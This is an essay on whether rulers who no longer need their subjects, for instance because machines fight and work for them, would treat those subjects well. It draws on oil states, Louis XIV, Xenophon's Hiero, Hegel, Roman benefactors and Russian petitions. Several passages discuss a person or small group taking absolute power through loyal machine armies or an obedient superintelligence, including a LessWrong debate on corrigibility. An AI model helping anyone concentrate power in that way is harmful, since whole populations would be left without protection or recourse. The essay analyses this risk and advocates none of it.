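Self-interest explanations of rulers' behavior are hard to test because a determined person can find a selfish motive for anything. In the Carnegie Council talk, Bueno de Mesquita called the ideologies of American political parties "window dressing" and described foreign aid as a payment for policy concessions. He may be right about both, but a cynic could have made similar claims if the facts had been different. A better test would compare rulers who had similar amounts of money but faced different threats.

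Rulers of oil states come close to not needing their people, and theorists have disagreed about how such rulers will treat them. Rentier state theorists thought that oil rulers would use welfare to keep people quiet. Others built formal models in which these rulers neglect their people, because schooling brings in little extra revenue and educated people cause trouble. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith consider a ruler who fears a revolution. He can appease potential revolutionaries with public goods, or take away the public goods that help them organise, such as free assembly and a free flow of information. His choice depends partly on where his revenue comes from.

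*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) begins with Oman under Sultan Qaboos and Equatorial Guinea under Teodoro Obiang. The two countries had similar resource income per head, and each was ruled by one autocrat from the 1970s onwards.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per head, 1995–2014 | slightly above $8,000 | slightly above $8,000 |
| Measure reported | child mortality | infant mortality |
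| Deaths per 1,000 live births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Deaths per 1,000 live births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Average for the region | 32 | 89 |

Oman's rate fell by 94% and Equatorial Guinea's by 59%. Eibl and Hertog label one measure infant mortality and the other child mortality. Infant mortality normally counts deaths before the first birthday and child mortality counts deaths before the fifth, so if the labels are accurate, the real gap is wider than it looks. However, the income figures start in 1995 and the mortality figures in 1971, so the table does not show that the two rulers had equal resources for the whole period.

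Even so, Obiang had plenty of money by the end, and most of his people were still extremely poor. His small entourage controlled the oil wealth, and the state barely functioned outside the security services. He also seems to have cared about his reputation, since he funded an international science prize.

### The rebellion in Dhofar

Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers were generous because they had been frightened. They base this on the British government's confidential records of its dealings with the sultans.

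Oman struck oil in the mid-1960s, when it was one of the poorest countries in its region and few of its people could read. Its ruler, Qaboos's father Sultan Said, dreaded debt and had a reputation as a miser. He stalled the few health and education projects he had started. He also believed that schooling led to rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". He allocated 75% of spending in his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education.

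By then he faced a rebellion anyway, which had begun in 1965 in the southern region of Dhofar. In 1968 the rebels declared themselves Marxists and set out to liberate the whole country and its neighbours. Their main grievance was that Oman stayed poor while its oil income grew and living standards rose in nearby states. Hunger and oppression mattered more to the ordinary fighters than Marxism did. In 1969 a second movement began to organise discontented young people in the rest of Oman, and in 1970 it attacked the army there. That July, Qaboos deposed his father with British support.

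The new sultan, Qaboos, ordered schools, clinics and water supplies within days of taking power. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from three in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil paid for both schools and soldiers, so Qaboos did not have to choose between them. In 1975 he still spent 45% of a much larger budget on defence and security, and by 1976 his forces had defeated the rebels in Dhofar.

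According to British records, Qaboos "fully realized the importance to the stability of the Sultanate" of rapid development. The records also contain hints that he cared about the people for their own sake. In 1966, before the rebels aimed to take the whole country, he complained in private that his father was cut off from the people. When he took power, he announced his anger and dismay that his father had not used the new wealth for their needs. He may have said this out of conviction or because it would be popular, and the records don't show which.

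Said is the more informative case on how rulers treat subjects they do not need. Oil revenue could pay for some kindness to his subjects, the comparison with neighbouring countries was embarrassing, and rebels were fighting him over how he treated his people, yet he did not give way. The rebel threat changed policy by getting him replaced. An army of loyal machines would probably have kept him on the throne, with his education budget still at 0.8%. It might also have made him less afraid of schools, but he would still have disliked spending money.

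### The wider comparison

Oman had an unusual sultan and many British advisers, so its case alone cannot prove a general rule. Eibl and Hertog therefore looked at oil states around the world. Nobody can observe how many Omani children would have gone to school without the rebellion, so they estimated such outcomes with the generalised synthetic control method. The method identifies trends shared over the years by countries that faced no such threat, and measures how closely the threatened country followed each trend before the threat appeared. It uses this to project what would have happened without the threat. The difference between the projection and what happened is the threat's estimated effect.

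The study counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per person from oil. It counted a country as threatened if an existing database rated the country's anti-government movements as a substantial danger to the regime. It then followed each threatened country for 15 years after the threat began.

In oil-rich countries that faced a movement to seize the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in those that did not. Access to health care and education also became more equal. The results for primary schools were mixed, perhaps because many countries were already close to full enrolment.

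The pattern in other countries fits the explanation. Separatist movements had no consistent effect on welfare in oil states, presumably because more schools do not satisfy people who want their region to secede. Movements to seize the central government had no consistent effect in countries without oil, whose governments found it harder to pay for both soldiers and schools. In countries with separatists and no oil, most measures of welfare got worse. A second statistical method gave the same main result.

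Physical repression rose after every kind of movement, whether or not the state had oil, so people in the threatened oil states got both more schools and more repression.

This seems to be good evidence that threats explain much of the generosity of oil states. Oil made generosity more affordable for all these rulers, and presumably most of them liked to be admired, yet those who faced a revolution did considerably more. This seems to count against the view that rulers will be generous simply because they can easily afford it and want esteem.

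Esteem may still have had an effect. Eibl and Hertog did not measure it, and their 15 points are the difference between two groups of rulers, so the figure leaves out anything both groups did for the sake of their reputations. The result also held for left-wing movements but not for the few religious or fascist ones. Eibl and Hertog suggest that this is because only the left demands redistribution, which welfare can satisfy. But left-wing movements also tell the world that the ruler is letting his people go hungry, so some of these rulers may have been ashamed as well as afraid.

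Eibl and Hertog also did not test whether an oil ruler who faces no threat treats his people worse than a ruler without oil does. Most earlier studies found that oil was bad for health and education, but many of them compared oil states with other countries at the same level of income. That comparison is biased against oil states, because oil can raise a country's income while its schools and hospitals remain those of a poor country. The few studies that avoided this problem found that resources improved people's lives on average. This weakens Drago and Laine's argument from the resource curse, although it may only mean that many oil rulers faced a threat.

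Every oil ruler also depends on other people. Qaboos needed soldiers, officials and foreign advisers, and even Obiang needs guards. Whether they treated their subjects well or badly, they did so knowing that others could still overthrow them.

Drago and Laine know the study but do not think it offers much hope. They argue that a ruler who gives in to threats still has an incentive to neglect people, that he could return to repression later, and that AI would let him spot nearly every threat early and put down revolts with drones. The point about withdrawing concessions looks weak for the states we have seen. Oman's left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but its government still provided generous services more than 40 years later. However, welfare lasts partly because rulers fear that cutting it would give opponents something to rally around, and a ruler with a reliable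 machine army would not need to fear that.

### People whom nobody needs

Every country already contains people its rulers don't need. Pensioners have stopped working, some severely disabled people never could work, and most prisoners presumably cost more to hold than they produce. None of these groups could overthrow a government. Yet most governments keep them alive, and some spend a great deal on them. This would be very surprising if rulers looked after only people who were useful or dangerous to them.

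The usual answer is that these people have protectors whom rulers need. Pensioners can vote in a democracy, and even in a dictatorship they have children who work and serve in the army. Workers also want pensions to be there when they retire. Disabled people and prisoners have relatives who would be angry if the state let them die, and even the Nazi regime met protests from families when it killed disabled people.

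In a fully automated state, pensioners could not be protected through relatives the ruler needs, because he would need a pensioner's daughter no more than the pensioner. Only his own relatives would matter to him, and they would probably do well. He would expect to grow old, but he would not need a public pension. If he thought he might lose power, he would have some reason to want powerless people treated decently, since he could become one of them. That reason would matter less to him the safer his machines made him feel.

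Still, borrowed leverage does not seem to explain everything. One example is a man who has been severely disabled from birth and has no living family. No voter expects to become him, and no one will go on strike on his behalf. Self-interest may explain a little of the support for his care, because parents of a disabled child worry about who will look after the child when they are dead. But many voters who have no such child also support his care, apparently because they think it would be wrong to abandon him. In a democracy these voters are, in a sense, his rulers, and they look after him even though they do not need him and he cannot hurt them.

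The claim that powerful people care about others only for what they can get from them is too strong. Many ordinary people would probably not let their subjects starve if they were suddenly given absolute power. But people do not usually get absolute power suddenly. If Bueno de Mesquita and Smith are right, the rulers who last put their supporters first and avoid spending money on anyone else. A ruler who had done that for decades before the machines arrived would be unlikely to start feeding everybody afterwards. The head of an AI company might come to power without that training, so the record of dictators would be weaker evidence of how he would behave.

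## The view that love of glory is as likely to harm

According to a third view, rulers want esteem badly enough to spend fortunes and start wars for it, but this desire can lead them to help or harm the people they rule. An ambitious ruler wants to be great, and the effect on his subjects depends on what his admirers consider great and which great achievements are still open to him.

### Lincoln on ambition

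Abraham Lincoln, then a 28-year-old Illinois state legislator, asked in *Report of Address Before the Young Men's Lyceum of Springfield, Illinois* (1838) how American political institutions might come to an end. He thought no foreign army could destroy them, so the danger had to come from inside the country. Much of the speech is about lynch mobs, which he feared would turn decent citizens against a government that failed to protect them. He then described the kind of person who might take advantage of that disaffection.

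Abraham Lincoln argued in 1838 that the founders had tied their hopes of fame to the success of self-government, which had since succeeded and earned them the credit. "This field of glory is harvested", he said, but ambitious people would go on being born, and they would want distinction as much as the founders had. They could not get it by maintaining what others had built. A seat in Congress or even the presidency would satisfy many able people, but not an Alexander, a Caesar or a Napoleon. Such a man would win distinction if he could, "whether at the expense of emancipating slaves, or enslaving freemen".

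Lincoln thought this man would be as willing to win fame by doing good as by doing harm, and perhaps more willing. But if others had already done the good deeds that bring fame, he would "set boldly to the task of pulling down".

The evidence in the speech is thin. Lincoln names three conquerors and appeals to the history of the world, but he does not count the ambitious people who found something useful to do. It is also doubtful that good deeds run out. American slaveholders held about two and a half million people in 1838, so an ambitious person could still win fame by ending slavery, as Lincoln later did. Napoleon is an awkward example too, because he acted both for and against slavery. He restored it in the French colonies in 1802, then banned the French slave trade in 1815, when he wanted to win over British opinion. Neither decision was mainly about glory, but no one could have predicted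 them from his ambition alone.

Machines might bring about the situation that Lincoln feared. If they routinely fed and healed everyone, a ruler who kept them running would only be maintaining an existing system, which would not win him glory. On Brennan and Pettit's account, kindness that requires no sacrifice already earns little esteem. Lincoln argued that a ruler who cannot get esteem that way will look for it elsewhere. He might find it in something harmless, such as settling other planets, or in something harmful.

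Lincoln thought that stopping such a man would require the people to be united, attached to their government and laws, and generally intelligent. A dependent population could have all these qualities and still have no means of stopping him.

### How admirers set the direction

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had named glory as a cause of violence almost two centuries earlier. In *Leviathan* (1651) he wrote that people quarrel over gain, safety and reputation. Quarrels over reputation can begin with trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion", or any other sign that someone undervalues us. He also noticed that some people enjoy contemplating their own power in acts of conquest, which they pursue further than their security requires.

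A ruler with unlimited machines and no rivals would have little left to gain or fear. On Hobbes's account that should make him less violent, though an insult could still provoke him.

Hobbes thought the desire for esteem could also do good. Elsewhere in *Leviathan* he says that the desire for praise disposes people to praiseworthy actions, meaning those that please people whose judgement they value, since nobody cares for the praise of people he despises. Suppose a king values the opinion of his nobles, his bishops and other kings. If the nobles admire victories, he has a reason to go to war. If the bishops admire religious unity, he has a reason to persecute heretics. He may also build an enormous palace because other kings will envy it. None of this requires anyone to be cruel. The king may never consider the peasants' hunger, because he does not want their admiration and the people he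 wants to impress do not notice how peasants live.

Competition strengthens the effect. Hobbes wrote in *De Cive* (1642) that glory is like honour in that if everyone has it, nobody does. Where rulers compete in conquest, each victory makes the next one of the same size less impressive, so a king has to fight more to keep his standing.

The wish for esteem tends to make rulers do more of whatever their admirers already value. People who expect it to protect a dependent population are assuming that those admirers care how that population is treated.

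### Louis XIV

Louis XIV of France, who governed in person from 1661 until his death in 1715, is a good case because he was open about his motives. In the memoirs prepared at his direction for his son, he said that a man's passion for glory does not cool once he has it. In 1663 his minister Colbert set up a small academy of scholars whose work included composing inscriptions for the king's medals and monuments.

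France was at war for roughly 30 of those 54 years. In 1672 Louis invaded the Dutch Republic, which had helped to halt his conquests in the Spanish Netherlands four years earlier. He also had commercial and strategic reasons, but the churchman François Fénelon, who taught the king's grandson, dismissed them. In a letter to Louis of about 1694, which the king probably never read, Fénelon wrote that the war had no basis except "glory and vengeance" and had led to all the later wars. He added that Louis's people were dying of hunger.

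The costs were very large:

- **Soldiers.** The historian John Lynn puts the army's real peak strength in the 1690s at about 340,000 men, from a population of a little over 20 million.
- **Money.** State spending was around 100 million livres a year in the early 1680s and passed 200 million in the worst years of the last war. Louis left debts of about 2 billion livres. Peasants paid much of the tax, because nobles and clergy were largely exempt from the main direct tax.
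- **Famine.** The historian Marcel Lachiver estimated that about 1.3 million more people than usual died in 1693 and 1694.

Bad weather ruined the harvests before that famine, so the war did not cause all the deaths. But the armies were buying grain while it was scarce, and years of heavy taxation had left many families with nothing in reserve.

Versailles, the most famous monument to Louis XIV's glory, cost far less than his wars. A common estimate is about 80 million livres over the whole reign, less than half of what the state spent in one bad year of war. But from 1685 Louis used up to 30,000 soldiers to dig a canal from the river Eure to supply the palace's fountains, and fever killed many of them. War interrupted the work in 1688, and the canal never brought water to Versailles.

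Louis XIV's treatment of French Protestants shows that a ruler can win praise for persecution when the admired quality is piety. In the early 1680s his officials quartered soldiers in Protestant homes to force the families to convert, and in 1685 he revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had given Protestants the right to worship. Roughly 150,000 to 200,000 of them fled the country. Many French Catholics were delighted. Bishop Bossuet, the most celebrated preacher in France, called the king a new Constantine, after the first Christian emperor of Rome. Louis was sincerely religious and may well have persecuted Protestants without such praise, but it gave him no reason to stop.

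Historians disagree about how far glory explains the reign. Lynn thinks that it mattered most in the early wars and that Louis fought the later ones largely to secure his frontiers. Other kings of the time also fought constantly, though some talked much less about glory. The wish for esteem seems to have done nothing to restrain Louis and probably made the early wars more likely.

The case carries over only in part to a ruler with machines. Louis's pursuit of glory was ruinous for French peasants because he needed them to pay and fight for it. Robots could build a palace or fight a war without taking anyone's bread, so the ruler's own subjects might hardly notice. People in the path of his armies would be no better off. In 1689 French troops burned Heidelberg, Mannheim, Speyer and Worms to deny their enemies the use of the region. A religious minority would be no safer either, since persecuting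 it never depended on needing its work. France lost many skilled craftsmen when the Protestants left, and even that did not deter Louis. His dependence on his subjects also limited his wars, and machines would weaken that limit because they don't tire or need food. By 1709 France was so exhausted that Louis offered humiliating terms for peace, although the talks failed.

On his deathbed he reportedly told his heir, a boy of five, not to imitate his taste for building or war, and to relieve the people, which he had not been able to do himself. By then he seems to have recognized that relieving the people was more admirable than building or war.

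### The urge to dominate

A vain ruler may want his subjects to be happy, if only so that they think well of him, but a ruler who enjoys power over others may want them to be unhappy. Users of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, argued about this in the comments on *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a post on how far Anthropic's AI model should defer to human control. The post's author had defended a version of the cheap-kindness argument.

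One commenter, probably Vladimir Slepnev, who writes there as cousin_it and later defended the same position in a joint post, was tired of hearing this argument. "Charity isn't the only nonzero urge that powerful people have", he wrote. They also have an urge to lord it over others, and he expected that urge to show more than charity would. He thought some powerless people would end up in pleasant places run by kind owners, and many others in places run by someone worse. When another user objected that kindness would take only 0.0001% of the rulers' wealth, he asked whether they might also have a 0.0002% wish to be your lord.

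This is a good reply to the argument from cost, because growth that makes kindness almost free does the same for cruelty. A tyrant would no longer have to weigh the expense of guards and prisons against his other pleasures. What he does would then depend on which of his wishes is stronger, rather than on cost.

It does not follow that one wish would cancel the other. The same ruler could feed everyone well and humiliate them. Another participant pointed out that slaves in the American South suffered a great deal but seldom had to fear death from hunger or exposure, and that in an astronomically rich society the slave's shed might be a whole moon. (He said that he was explaining the prediction, not endorsing it.)

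It is much harder to say whether the urge to dominate is usually the stronger one. The user who had corrected the percentage thought that most people have more empathy than sadism, since more of them give a little to charity than spit on homeless people for fun. He was willing to rename Sunday in a ruler's honour for ever in return for a little generosity. Others answered that people who gain power are not like most people, and that crowds once burned cats for entertainment. Nobody in the exchange counted how often powerful people had been cruel for the sake of it, so the disagreement rests largely on examples.

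*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay that grew out of that joint post, makes the fullest case against Slepnev. ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) It argues that historical cruelty mostly had a practical purpose. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese for rubber, and Russian landowners forced income out of their serfs, often when they faced ruin themselves. Competition for power also made rulers worse, since losing it could mean death for them and their families. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be rich, safe and well informed. According to the essay, such security "probably purifies" people over time, and most would rather be a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy. The essay estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a truly horrible person ends up in control, with large uncertainty.

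The argument is right that machines would remove many practical reasons for cruelty, but its own example, serfdom, included cruelty that had no practical purpose. The author, who knows about serfdom only from asking AI models, concedes that landowners' sexual exploitation of serfs was probably not rare. This didn't earn landowners income or protect them from rivals. They did it because they wanted to and could, and they would still have wanted to if they had been safer.

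The optimistic case also needs the ruler to reflect and improve. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* objects that most people would never think of asking an AI to help them become wiser. It describes the optimist as assuming a small, constant daily chance that the ruler will ask. Suppose that chance is one in 10,000. If it stays constant, he has a 97% chance of asking within a century. If it halves every year as he settles into his habits, the chance that he ever asks is about 7%. So even if one request would put everything right, a great deal depends on whether long years of comfort make a person more or less curious about his faults, and nobody has observed a ruler with that much comfort or that many years.

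### Experiments on power and respect

Psychologists have tested the narrower question of whether powerful people treat others better when they feel respected. They distinguish power, which is control over things other people want, from status, which is respect from others. A customs officer, for example, may have a lot of power but little status.

Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Adam Galinsky varied power and status separately in *The destructive nature of power without status* (2012). They randomly assigned 213 participants to a high-status role ("idea producer") or a low-status one ("worker"), with either high or low power. Participants then chose tasks that a partner would have to perform to qualify for a $50 prize draw. Some tasks were harmless, and others were demeaning, such as barking like a dog or saying "I am filthy". Participants with high power and low status chose more demeaning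 tasks than any other group. The researchers think this happened because low status feels bad and power frees people to act on bad feelings.

Eric Anicich and the same three researchers reported similar results in 2016, in five more studies that included people's conflicts with colleagues at work. The finding is therefore less likely to be a fluke of one task, although these studies are not an independent replication.

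In *Differentiating the effects of status and power* (2012), Steven Blader and Ya-Ru Chen reported five studies of how fairly people divided things with others and how fairly they treated others when making decisions. Status was associated with more fairness and power with less. The effect of power depended on how much people were oriented towards others.

Their last two studies varied status and power together, as Fast and his colleagues had done. Status made people fairer when they had little power but not when they had a lot, which is discouraging because rulers are powerful. Fast and his colleagues found that respect made powerful participants less likely to humiliate others, while these studies found that it did not make them fairer. Both could be true, since a respected ruler might have less desire to make people grovel and still give them no say and a poor share.

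Laboratory experiments that assign people to roles provide only limited evidence about rulers. Because the assignment is random, they can show that the role caused the behaviour, which no study of actual kings can do. But the participants had not fought for their power. They held it for minutes, over a trivial prize, and knew that researchers would see what they chose. Their low status also came from a job title they could not change, while a ruler can surround himself with people who treat him as a genius. The experiments do make it plausible that contempt for a powerful person is dangerous.

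### Whether honouring a ruler would help

Some people might take this as practical advice. If powerful people are less inclined to degrade others when they feel respected, a dependent population could honour its ruler with small concessions, such as renaming a day of the week, and hope to be left alone.

Respect could protect people by soothing the ruler or by giving him something to lose. If he receives respect whatever he does, it can only soothe him, and it gives him no reason to feed anyone. For respect to influence his conduct, people have to give him more of it when he behaves well than when he behaves badly.

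People would have to carry out their threat to stop respecting a ruler just when he is most dangerous. If he loses their respect by mistreating them, he has power without status, and in the experiments people in that position were the most inclined to humiliate others. Citizens who can vote him out or refuse to work can despise him at less risk, but a dependent population would be taking a serious risk and might well decide to keep praising him.

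Even freely given respect protects the powerless only if people give it for the right things. The city of Paris granted Louis XIV the title "the Great" in 1680, after his victories in the Dutch war. He had good reason to feel respected, yet five years later he revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had granted toleration to French Protestants.

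## How far wanting the approval of subjects has protected them

If a ruler wants his subjects' good opinion, they can withhold it even when they have no other power over him. This helps them only if he values praise from people who fear him, and writers since antiquity have doubted that a ruler could value such praise.

### Whether praise from powerless people is worth having

In *Hiero*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Xenophon imagines the poet Simonides asking Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse, whether tyrants enjoy life more than other people. Simonides expects that they do, partly because everyone praises whatever a tyrant does and nobody insults him to his face. Hiero replies that he takes no pleasure in silence when he knows people are thinking ill of him, or in praise he suspects is flattery. Simonides concedes that praise is sweetest from people who are completely free.

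Hiero has the same complaint about honours. People rise from their seats for him and make way in the street, but they do it out of fear. They also give large presents to people they hate, hoping to avoid harm. He calls such tributes "acts of slavery". He is like Adam Smith's litigant, who gets no comfort from winning because he has bribed the judges.

Simonides advises him to earn sincere praise by doing people good:

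- He should leave punishments to others and hand out prizes himself, for good farming, honest dealing or the discovery of a new source of revenue. Prizes cost little, and people work very hard for them.
- His mercenaries, whom the citizens resent, should guard the citizens' lives and farms as well as his own.
- He should spend his money on the city's walls, temples and harbours rather than on his palace.
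- He should stop racing chariots against private citizens and compete with other rulers to make his city the most fortunate.

If he does all this, the poet promises, his subjects will adore him and defend him with their lives.

A population would do very well under a ruler who followed this advice. But Simonides also tells Hiero to keep the mercenaries, because some people grow unruly when they have everything they want. Hiero would still hear praise from people under armed guard, and Simonides does not explain how Hiero could tell whether it was sincere. The dialogue ends with Simonides' speech, so Hiero never replies. Simonides is also thinking only of citizens. He suggests using the mercenaries to stop slaves from murdering their masters, among other jobs, and does not consider that Hiero might want the slaves' good opinion.

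Hiero also had practical reasons for wanting affection. He feared assassination, even by his own guards, and he could not kill or imprison all his enemies because he would then have no subjects left. Loyal machines would end both worries. They would not help with his complaint about flattery, and using them to spy might make it worse. According to Aristotle, the real Hiero sent eavesdroppers to gatherings, and people who fear eavesdroppers speak less freely.

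The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel argued in *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) that a master gets little from his slave's respect because he does not respect the slave. Hiero's trouble is that he cannot tell whether praise is sincere, but Hegel's master would gain little even from sincere praise.

Hegel imagines two people who fight because each wants the other to recognise him as free. If one kills the other, nobody is left to recognise the winner. If one surrenders to save his life, he becomes a slave, and the winner gets recognition that Hegel calls "one-sided and unequal". *What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025), a critical study of the argument, distinguishes two ways in which the master is supposed to defeat himself. He wanted complete independence but relies on the slave's work. He also wanted recognition from an equal but gets it from someone he treats as an inferior.

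Machines would free Hegel's master from relying on the slave's work, but he would still lack recognition from an equal. He might respond by freeing his subjects so that their opinion of him counted. A reading of Hegel on Cambridge University Press's blog treats mutual respect for equal rights as the true outcome of the relation between master and slave, though Hegel reaches it only much later in the *Phenomenology of Spirit*.

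Giving up power would be best for the subjects, but a tyrant is unlikely to do it. When Simonides asks why no tyrant ever gives up such a wretched life, Hiero answers that he could never repay everyone he has robbed, or die enough times to make up for everyone he has killed. A ruler with machine guards could avoid such punishment by keeping all his power while letting people speak freely. He would then hear some honest praise along with criticism, and he could withdraw the permission whenever he disliked what he heard. Or he could free only the few people whose admiration he wanted.

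The master could also seek recognition from his equals. The philosopher Allen Wood, quoted in *What's Wrong with the Master?*, pointed out that members of a privileged race, caste or class can recognise one another as persons while treating everyone else as nonpersons. Robert Brandom, another philosopher, later compared the master to a celebrity who despises his admirers and so has to see himself in "a mirror of morons". But a celebrity can befriend other celebrities, and a master can likewise turn to other masters, which is much easier than freeing anyone. This fits Barker's evidence that rulers are fairly indifferent to what ordinary people think of them.

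Some masters may not want recognition at all. Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who wrote about colonial rule, argued that the masters he described laughed at the slave's consciousness and wanted "not recognition but work". If machines did the work, a master like this would want nothing from the slave.

### Gifts for honour in Greek and Roman cities

For several centuries rich people in Greek and Roman cities paid for public buildings and entertainments, and their fellow citizens gave them statues, inscriptions and applause in return. Historians call this custom euergetism, from the Greek word for a benefactor. According to Rogers's *The Gift and Society in Roman Asia*, benefactors in the cities of Roman Asia paid for festivals, baths and gymnasia, and gave out money or grain during famines, earthquakes and plagues. These cities are a good place to look for evidence that wanting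 the esteem of ordinary people makes the powerful treat them well.

The French historian Paul Veyne gave the custom its most famous interpretation in *Bread and Circuses* (1976). *Giving for a return* (Zuiderhoek, 2009) summarises his view. Veyne held that benefactors got no clear economic, social or political advantage from their generosity, and that they gave to emphasise the distance between themselves and their fellow citizens and because they enjoyed giving. If Veyne was right, a ruler who needed nothing might go on giving for the same reasons. But he might not give what people needed most, because paying for a theatre can satisfy both motives.

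Benefactors seem to have given less than their monuments suggest. In *Citizens, elites and benefactors*, Zuiderhoek (2006) studied more than 500 recorded gifts from Asia Minor, in what is now Turkey, between the first and fourth centuries AD. He estimated a typical city's yearly total from a selection of the most expensive gifts on record, which should make the estimate too high. The total was still only a few per cent of the local elite's income. He returned to this estimate in *The size and nature of gifts* (2009) and argued against the textbook view that benefactors kept the cities solvent.

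Ancient benefactors apparently gave a larger share of their income than the 1% in Scott Alexander's calculation, yet Zuiderhoek thinks it very unlikely that their gifts did much for the living standards of most townspeople. Their cities were far poorer than the economy Alexander has in mind, so the same percentage bought much less. The choice of gifts also mattered. Public buildings were the most important and most expensive kind, but most of these gifts paid for only part of a building, such as some decoration, a repair or a few columns for a temple. A city could have paid for its normal amenities out of tolls, market dues and other revenue.

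Benefactors also handed out money, grain and olive oil, and they gave more to people of higher rank. At Sillyon, in the south of Asia Minor, a rich woman named Menodora gave each city councillor more than 80 denarii and each ordinary citizen about nine. The councillors were already rich, since the law required them to own property worth at least 25,000 denarii. Menodora did more for the poor by setting up a fund of 300,000 denarii for the upkeep of children.

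The tenant farmers and slaves who worked the benefactors' estates got least. Their labour produced much of the benefactors' money, and on Zuiderhoek's account they bore most of the exploitation. Townspeople met the rich mainly as magistrates, customers and benefactors, which made it easier to accept them as natural leaders. Most surviving inscriptions come from cities, so some gifts to villages may have left no trace. Even so, the landowners seem to have treated townspeople, whose honours they wanted, much better than the farm workers, whom they needed more.

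The townspeople could threaten the rich as well as applaud them. In the late first century, during a grain shortage at Prusa in north-west Asia Minor, a crowd set out with stones and fire for the house of the orator Dio. He had been spending money on a colonnade, and the crowd suspected him of keeping back grain. They turned back before reaching the house, and the next day Dio scolded them and said he had already done more than his share for the city. Every other rich man in Prusa would have heard about the crowd's march.

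Zuiderhoek therefore rejects the idea that the gifts were disinterested. He thinks they made the rule of a few rich families seem legitimate while the gap between rich and poor was growing and several cities had open conflicts. The gifts were also aimed at other rich people, because elite families died out quickly and newcomers needed to prove that they had the old elite's virtues. Domingo Gygax and Zuiderhoek (2021) likewise think the custom lasted so long partly because wealth, fame and power had to be legitimated in a Greek city.

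The timing gives this explanation some support. Recorded giving peaked around the middle of the second century, when inequality was rising fast, and fell sharply after about AD 220. By then the central government was taking over more of the administration, and Zuiderhoek argues that keeping the peace in each city mattered less to the people who ran it. If benefactors had been giving only for pleasure, it is hard to see why they would have given less. But the empire was in serious trouble in the third century, and people were putting up fewer inscriptions of every kind, so actual giving may have fallen less than recorded giving.

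Veyne and Zuiderhoek could both be partly right. A benefactor who was nervous about the crowd might still have loved being generous. But the people whose esteem he wanted could riot. Much of what he gave was ornamental, and very little went to people who could do little to harm him or help his reputation.

### Petitions that hold rulers to their own claims

People who have no gifts to exchange can still remind a ruler of what he says about himself. If he claims to be the father of his people, they can ask him to behave like one.

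The political scientist James Scott explains how this happens in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). *Analyzing peasant consciousness*, a blog post about the book, quotes his definition of a "public transcript" as "the open interaction between subordinates and those who dominate". In this interaction, the powerful present a flattering account of their rule, and subordinates act as if they accept it. The "hidden transcript" is what subordinates say among themselves, out of the ruler's hearing. A slave might praise his master to his face and curse him in the slave quarters. On this view, Hiero was right to distrust what people said to him.

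Scott also saw that the flattering account can be useful to the people who have to listen to it. A ruler who wants subjects to accept his rule has to explain why it is good for them, and the explanation amounts to a set of promises. They can then complain that he has not kept them without seeming disloyal. (According to a reader's comment on the post, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell objected to Scott's earlier work that peasants often resign themselves to exploitation because they think it inevitable. People in that state of mind would not expect much from a promise.)

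Russian peasants made such complaints for centuries. Many said that the tsar loved them and that wicked officials and landlords were hiding their suffering from him or suppressing his decrees. In *Rebels in the Name of the Tsar* (1976), the historian Daniel Field concluded that nobody could be sure whether they believed this, but that they professed their faith "in forms, and only in those forms, that corresponded to their interests". A peasant who refused to pay his landlord could say he was obeying the tsar. If soldiers came, he could plead that he was a simple man who had been misled, and officials who liked to think of peasants as loyal and childlike had some reason to accept the excuse. The belief, or the show of it, was so useful that revolutionaries trying to organise an uprising in the Chigirin district of Ukraine in the 1870s forged a charter from the tsar, and about a thousand peasants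 joined them.

One of Field's cases followed the abolition of serfdom in 1861. Alexander II's terms required the peasants to keep working for their landlords for the time being and to pay for their land. At Bezdna, in Kazan province, a peasant named Anton Petrov, who could read a little, studied the long statute and announced that he had found the "true liberty" in it, though the tsar had promised no such thing. Thousands of people gathered around his house to protect him. When they refused to give him up, soldiers fired on the unarmed crowd and killed at least 50 people. A firing squad shot Petrov a week later, and Alexander approved of what his general had done.

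The peasants had appealed to Alexander's reputation as their liberator. He cared about that reputation, but this did not help them because he also decided what he had promised. The peasants did have some power over him, because his state depended on their taxes and recruits and could not easily survive a general revolt. In 1856 he had warned the nobles of Moscow that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait until it began to abolish itself from below. He may also have thought serfdom wrong, but he used the argument he expected the nobles to understand.

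The most famous petition came from workers in St Petersburg, Nicholas II's capital, where more than 100,000 were on strike. On Sunday 9 January 1905 (22 January in the western calendar), a priest, Georgy Gapon, led tens of thousands of them and their families towards the Winter Palace to ask the tsar for "justice and protection". They carried icons and portraits of him. In the petition, they described their poverty, blamed officials and employers for it, and made some very large demands, including an eight-hour day, an elected constituent assembly and an end to the war with Japan.

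Nicholas was outside the city. Ministers had told him about the march the evening before, but he did not come back. Soldiers stopped the columns in several places and fired. The government's count eventually reached 130 dead, and many historians think the true number was higher. Nicholas wrote in his diary that it had been a painful day. Ten days later he received 34 workers whom officials had picked. He told them that he believed in the working people's devotion to him and therefore forgave them. He also gave 50,000 roubles to the victims' families.

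Nicholas clearly wanted his people to love him, and he kept believing that they did. Peasants had long excused the tsar as a good man deceived by bad officials, and Nicholas now excused the workers in the same way, telling them that agitators had deceived them. This let him dismiss their complaint and still believe that they loved him. Later that year he accepted a badge from the Union of the Russian People, a violently antisemitic monarchist movement whose members assured him that ordinary Russians adored him. A ruler who wants his subjects' approval can decide that only some of them are the real people and listen to those.

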